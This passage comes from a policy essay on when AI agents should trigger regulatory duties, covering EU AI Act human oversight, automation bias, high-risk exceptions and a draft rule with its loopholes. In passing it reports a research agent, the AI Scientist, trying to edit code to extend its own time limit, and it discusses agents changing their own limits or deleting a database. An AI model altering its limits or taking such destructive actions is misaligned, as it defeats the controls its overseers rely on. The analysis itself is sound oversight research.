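These articles list what a supervisor must have and be able to do, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that she must catch. A deployer could give a trained recruiter full authority and a manageable workload, and she might still approve everything. Schwemer and Koivisto object that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor and interpret a system, intervene, and decide when to stop it.

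#### The wording on automation bias

Article 14 also requires that supervisors be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find several problems with this provision, which they believe is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

The duty falls on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and incentives. For example, paying a recruiter for each application she clears can undo the effect of even a careful on-screen warning. The provision also requires awareness of the bias but does not directly regulate the bias itself. Awareness may not be enough if, as Green reports, people keep over-relying on machines after being told to verify them.

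Enforcement is harder still. To show that a supervisor relied too much on the system, an authority needs to know what the supervisor should have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. A regulator could then at least check whether a provider had used methods known to help.

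#### Exceptions under Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. It must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by type.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects departures from past patterns of decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
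- It does preparatory work, such as translating documents.

No exception applies if the system profiles people, so an agent that ranks applicants by likely performance remains high-risk. The third condition reintroduces a version of the monitoring trigger because it depends partly on "proper" human review.

Providers decide whether an exception applies, but they must document that assessment, show it to authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. Regulators can therefore see which providers have claimed an exception, whereas New York's inspectors cannot see which employers have decided that the city's hiring law doesn't cover them.

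#### How agents fit

The Act does not define agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that it regulates AI systems by function, and that an agent easily meets its definition of an AI system. They classify a recruitment agent as high-risk. A customer-service agent that pays refunds is mainly subject to transparency rules and data protection law, unless the deployer connects it to decisions about credit or insurance. Transparency rules also apply to a coding agent, and EU cybersecurity law may apply if its code goes into products. So neither the refund agent nor a coding agent with access to a live database would ordinarily need a supervisor under Articles 14 and 26.

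The Commission's draft closes off one way to avoid the duties for agents on the list. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), several systems whose outputs each influence a decision count as one system. The shop could not avoid them by dividing recruitment among three agents that each look clerical.

Providers can still avoid some duties through how they describe a system, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. WSGR Data Advisor advises providers to avoid promotional or contractual language that promotes high-risk uses. For example, the developer of a general-purpose office agent can state that it is not for recruitment. If a shop uses the agent to screen applicants anyway, the shop may take on the provider's duties, though it is less able to perform them than the developer. The amended Act does not oblige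 a developer that clearly ruled out such a use to hand over its documentation.

#### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments did not change Articles 14 and 26. They mention "Agentic AI" only once, in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, and that mention creates no duty for deployers.

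Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer could sell its hiring agent before December 2027 and keep selling the same model afterwards. The exemption gives it a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the agent safer.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Most of the standards that might make those demands more precise are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the duties apply, nobody can say from experience whether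 a duty to supervise produces better supervisors than an exemption for having a supervisor.

### Five other triggers

The refund agent is one example. Another is a software company's coding agent, which edits code, runs commands overnight and has a password for the live customer database.

**Capability to run unwatched.** Duties could apply to any agent able to finish its task without a person, much as the British test for self-driving cars depends on what the car can do. Adding a clicker would not change whether the duties apply. Both agents qualify, but so does an agent that only does arithmetic, so this trigger barely separates dangerous agents from harmless ones. Interface proposes a graded version in which liability moves from the user to the developer as autonomy rises. It expects this to encourage controls such as approval steps, but a developer might also add a needless one to keep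 its agent at a lower level. The British test avoids much of this problem because a car must be safe as well as able to drive itself.

Duties could depend on the worst harm an agent can do and whether anyone can undo it. Editing a separate copy of the code is easy to reverse, while deleting the customer database may not be. A regulator can check this from the agent's permissions without guessing what anyone was thinking. The company can lighten its duties by taking away the agent's database password or keeping a working backup, and either step makes customers safer. This approach works poorly for many small harms, such as thousands of wrongly refused refunds.

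A **scale** trigger deals with that gap by counting actions or people affected. The refund agent's logs make the count easy to verify. But a volume threshold might exempt the coding agent, which could ruin the company's customers with one command. A deployer also gains nothing under this trigger by making each action safer.

Regulators could give lighter duties to deployers whose safeguards have a high measured catch rate, meaning they stop most planted errors. Human reviewers and software would be judged by the same measure, so deployers would no longer be penalized for replacing a weak reviewer with a better check. However, a catch rate doesn't measure how often the agent errs, so a deployer with an error-prone agent and strong safeguards could get lighter duties than one with a safer agent and weak safeguards. The coding agent would also need separate catch rates for dangerous commands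 and silent defects.

**The law could presume that an agent is unsupervised** unless the deployer proves otherwise. The refund shop could not prove supervision, because its timestamps show three-second approvals. The software company would need to show that the developer's standing rules had not approved most commands automatically. Like Colorado's presumption of influence, this gives deployers a reason to keep records, but duties would still depend on whether a person supervises the agent. Unless the proof can include automated checks, a company with excellent software and no reviewer would still owe every duty.

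| Trigger | Tracks risk | Observable | Resists avoidance | Rewards safer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person supervises | Weakly | Presence yes, attention hardly | Poorly | Rewards adding people, even ineffective ones |
| Listed use (EU AI Act) | By field, not by action | Mostly | Partly; the provider describes the purpose | Little |
| Can run unwatched | Weakly; most agents qualify | Yes | Well against added watchers, less well against needless prompts | Only if the law also tests safety |
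| Severity and reversibility | Well, except for many small harms | Yes, from permissions | Partly; deployers can split actions | Yes |
| Scale | Well for small, repeated harms | Yes, from logs | Partly; deployers can split volume | No |
| Measured catch rate | Only alongside error rate and stakes | Only through testing | Only if an outsider sets the test | Yes |
| Presumed unsupervised | No better than the monitoring trigger | Better; the deployer supplies the evidence | Better | Rewards real reviewers, and software if it counts as proof |

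### A draft rule and how to break it

No single trigger passes all four tests, but some cover each other's gaps. A combined rule might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. This rule applies to a deployer whose AI agent can take a listed action, whether or not a person approves, monitors or reviews it.
2. The listed actions are (a) moving more than $50,000 a month in total; (b) deleting or altering records that the deployer cannot restore within a day; (c) releasing software to people outside the organisation; and (d) refusing requests from more than 1,000 people a year.
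3. The deployer must register the agent, report serious incidents and commission an independent audit every year.
4. The deployer may skip the audit for a listed action if an independent tester plants 19 errors of that kind and the deployer's safeguards, human and automated together, stop at least 13.
5. The regulator will presume that a safeguard stops nothing until a test shows otherwise.
6. A person affected by a listed action may ask a trained employee with the authority to reverse it to reconsider the case.

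The refund agent pays out about $500,000 a month, so the rule covers it. The shop gets no relief for the employee who always clicks yes, because she would stop none of the planted errors. If the payment system rejects any refund above the item's price and an automated check reads each order, the shop may well pass the test without her. The software company can take its agent outside paragraph 2(b) by removing the database password.

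The shop's lawyers would probably start with the thresholds, since eleven subsidiaries that each pay out $46,000 a month would all fall below the limit. To prevent this, the rule would have to add together every agent that a deployer and its affiliates run, much as the Commission's draft combines linked systems.

A shop could also keep retaking the test until it passed. Safeguards that catch only half of all errors have an 8% chance of passing a single test, but about an even chance of passing at least one of eight. If the check is automated, the shop could run all eight tests in an afternoon. Testers would therefore have to register each test before it starts, and every result would have to count. The regulator would also need a say in choosing the planted errors, because a tester who depends on the shop for business has a reason to pick easy ones.

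The phrase "can take" is harder to fix, because an agent may reach a listed action indirectly, by writing a script that runs later or by changing its own limits. Passi and Singh describe an experimental research agent, the AI Scientist, that ran into a time limit and tried to edit the code to extend it. If the rule covers indirect routes, it covers nearly any agent with a browser and a company login, including one that only books train tickets. Deployers could avoid the rule by setting limits that the agent cannot alter, which is a useful incentive, but a small business may not know how.

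Model updates create a similar dilemma. If every update voids the test result, deployers will put off security fixes. If no update does, a deployer can pass with an expensive model and switch to a cheap one the next day. Rerunning the automated part of the test after each update would be affordable, but retesting the human reviewers every week is not feasible.

The pass mark is also far too low for losses that nobody can repair. Suppose the coding agent tries to delete the customer database five times a year and its safeguards stop 80% of attempts. The company will probably pass the test and still lose the database about once a year. Paragraph 4 should not apply to such losses. Instead, the company should have to remove the agent's permission to delete the database or prove that its backup works.

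Better wording cannot fix the rule for the shop's hiring agent. If the agent rejects more than 1,000 applicants a year, paragraph 2(d) applies, and a tester has to plant clearly wrong rejections. The tester can do this with clerical errors, such as a misread date or an overlooked qualification. But when two plausible candidates compete for one job, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, which is the difficulty Laux and Ruschemeier see in proving automation bias. The agent could pass a test on clerical errors while consistently marking down applicants who had taken time off to raise children.
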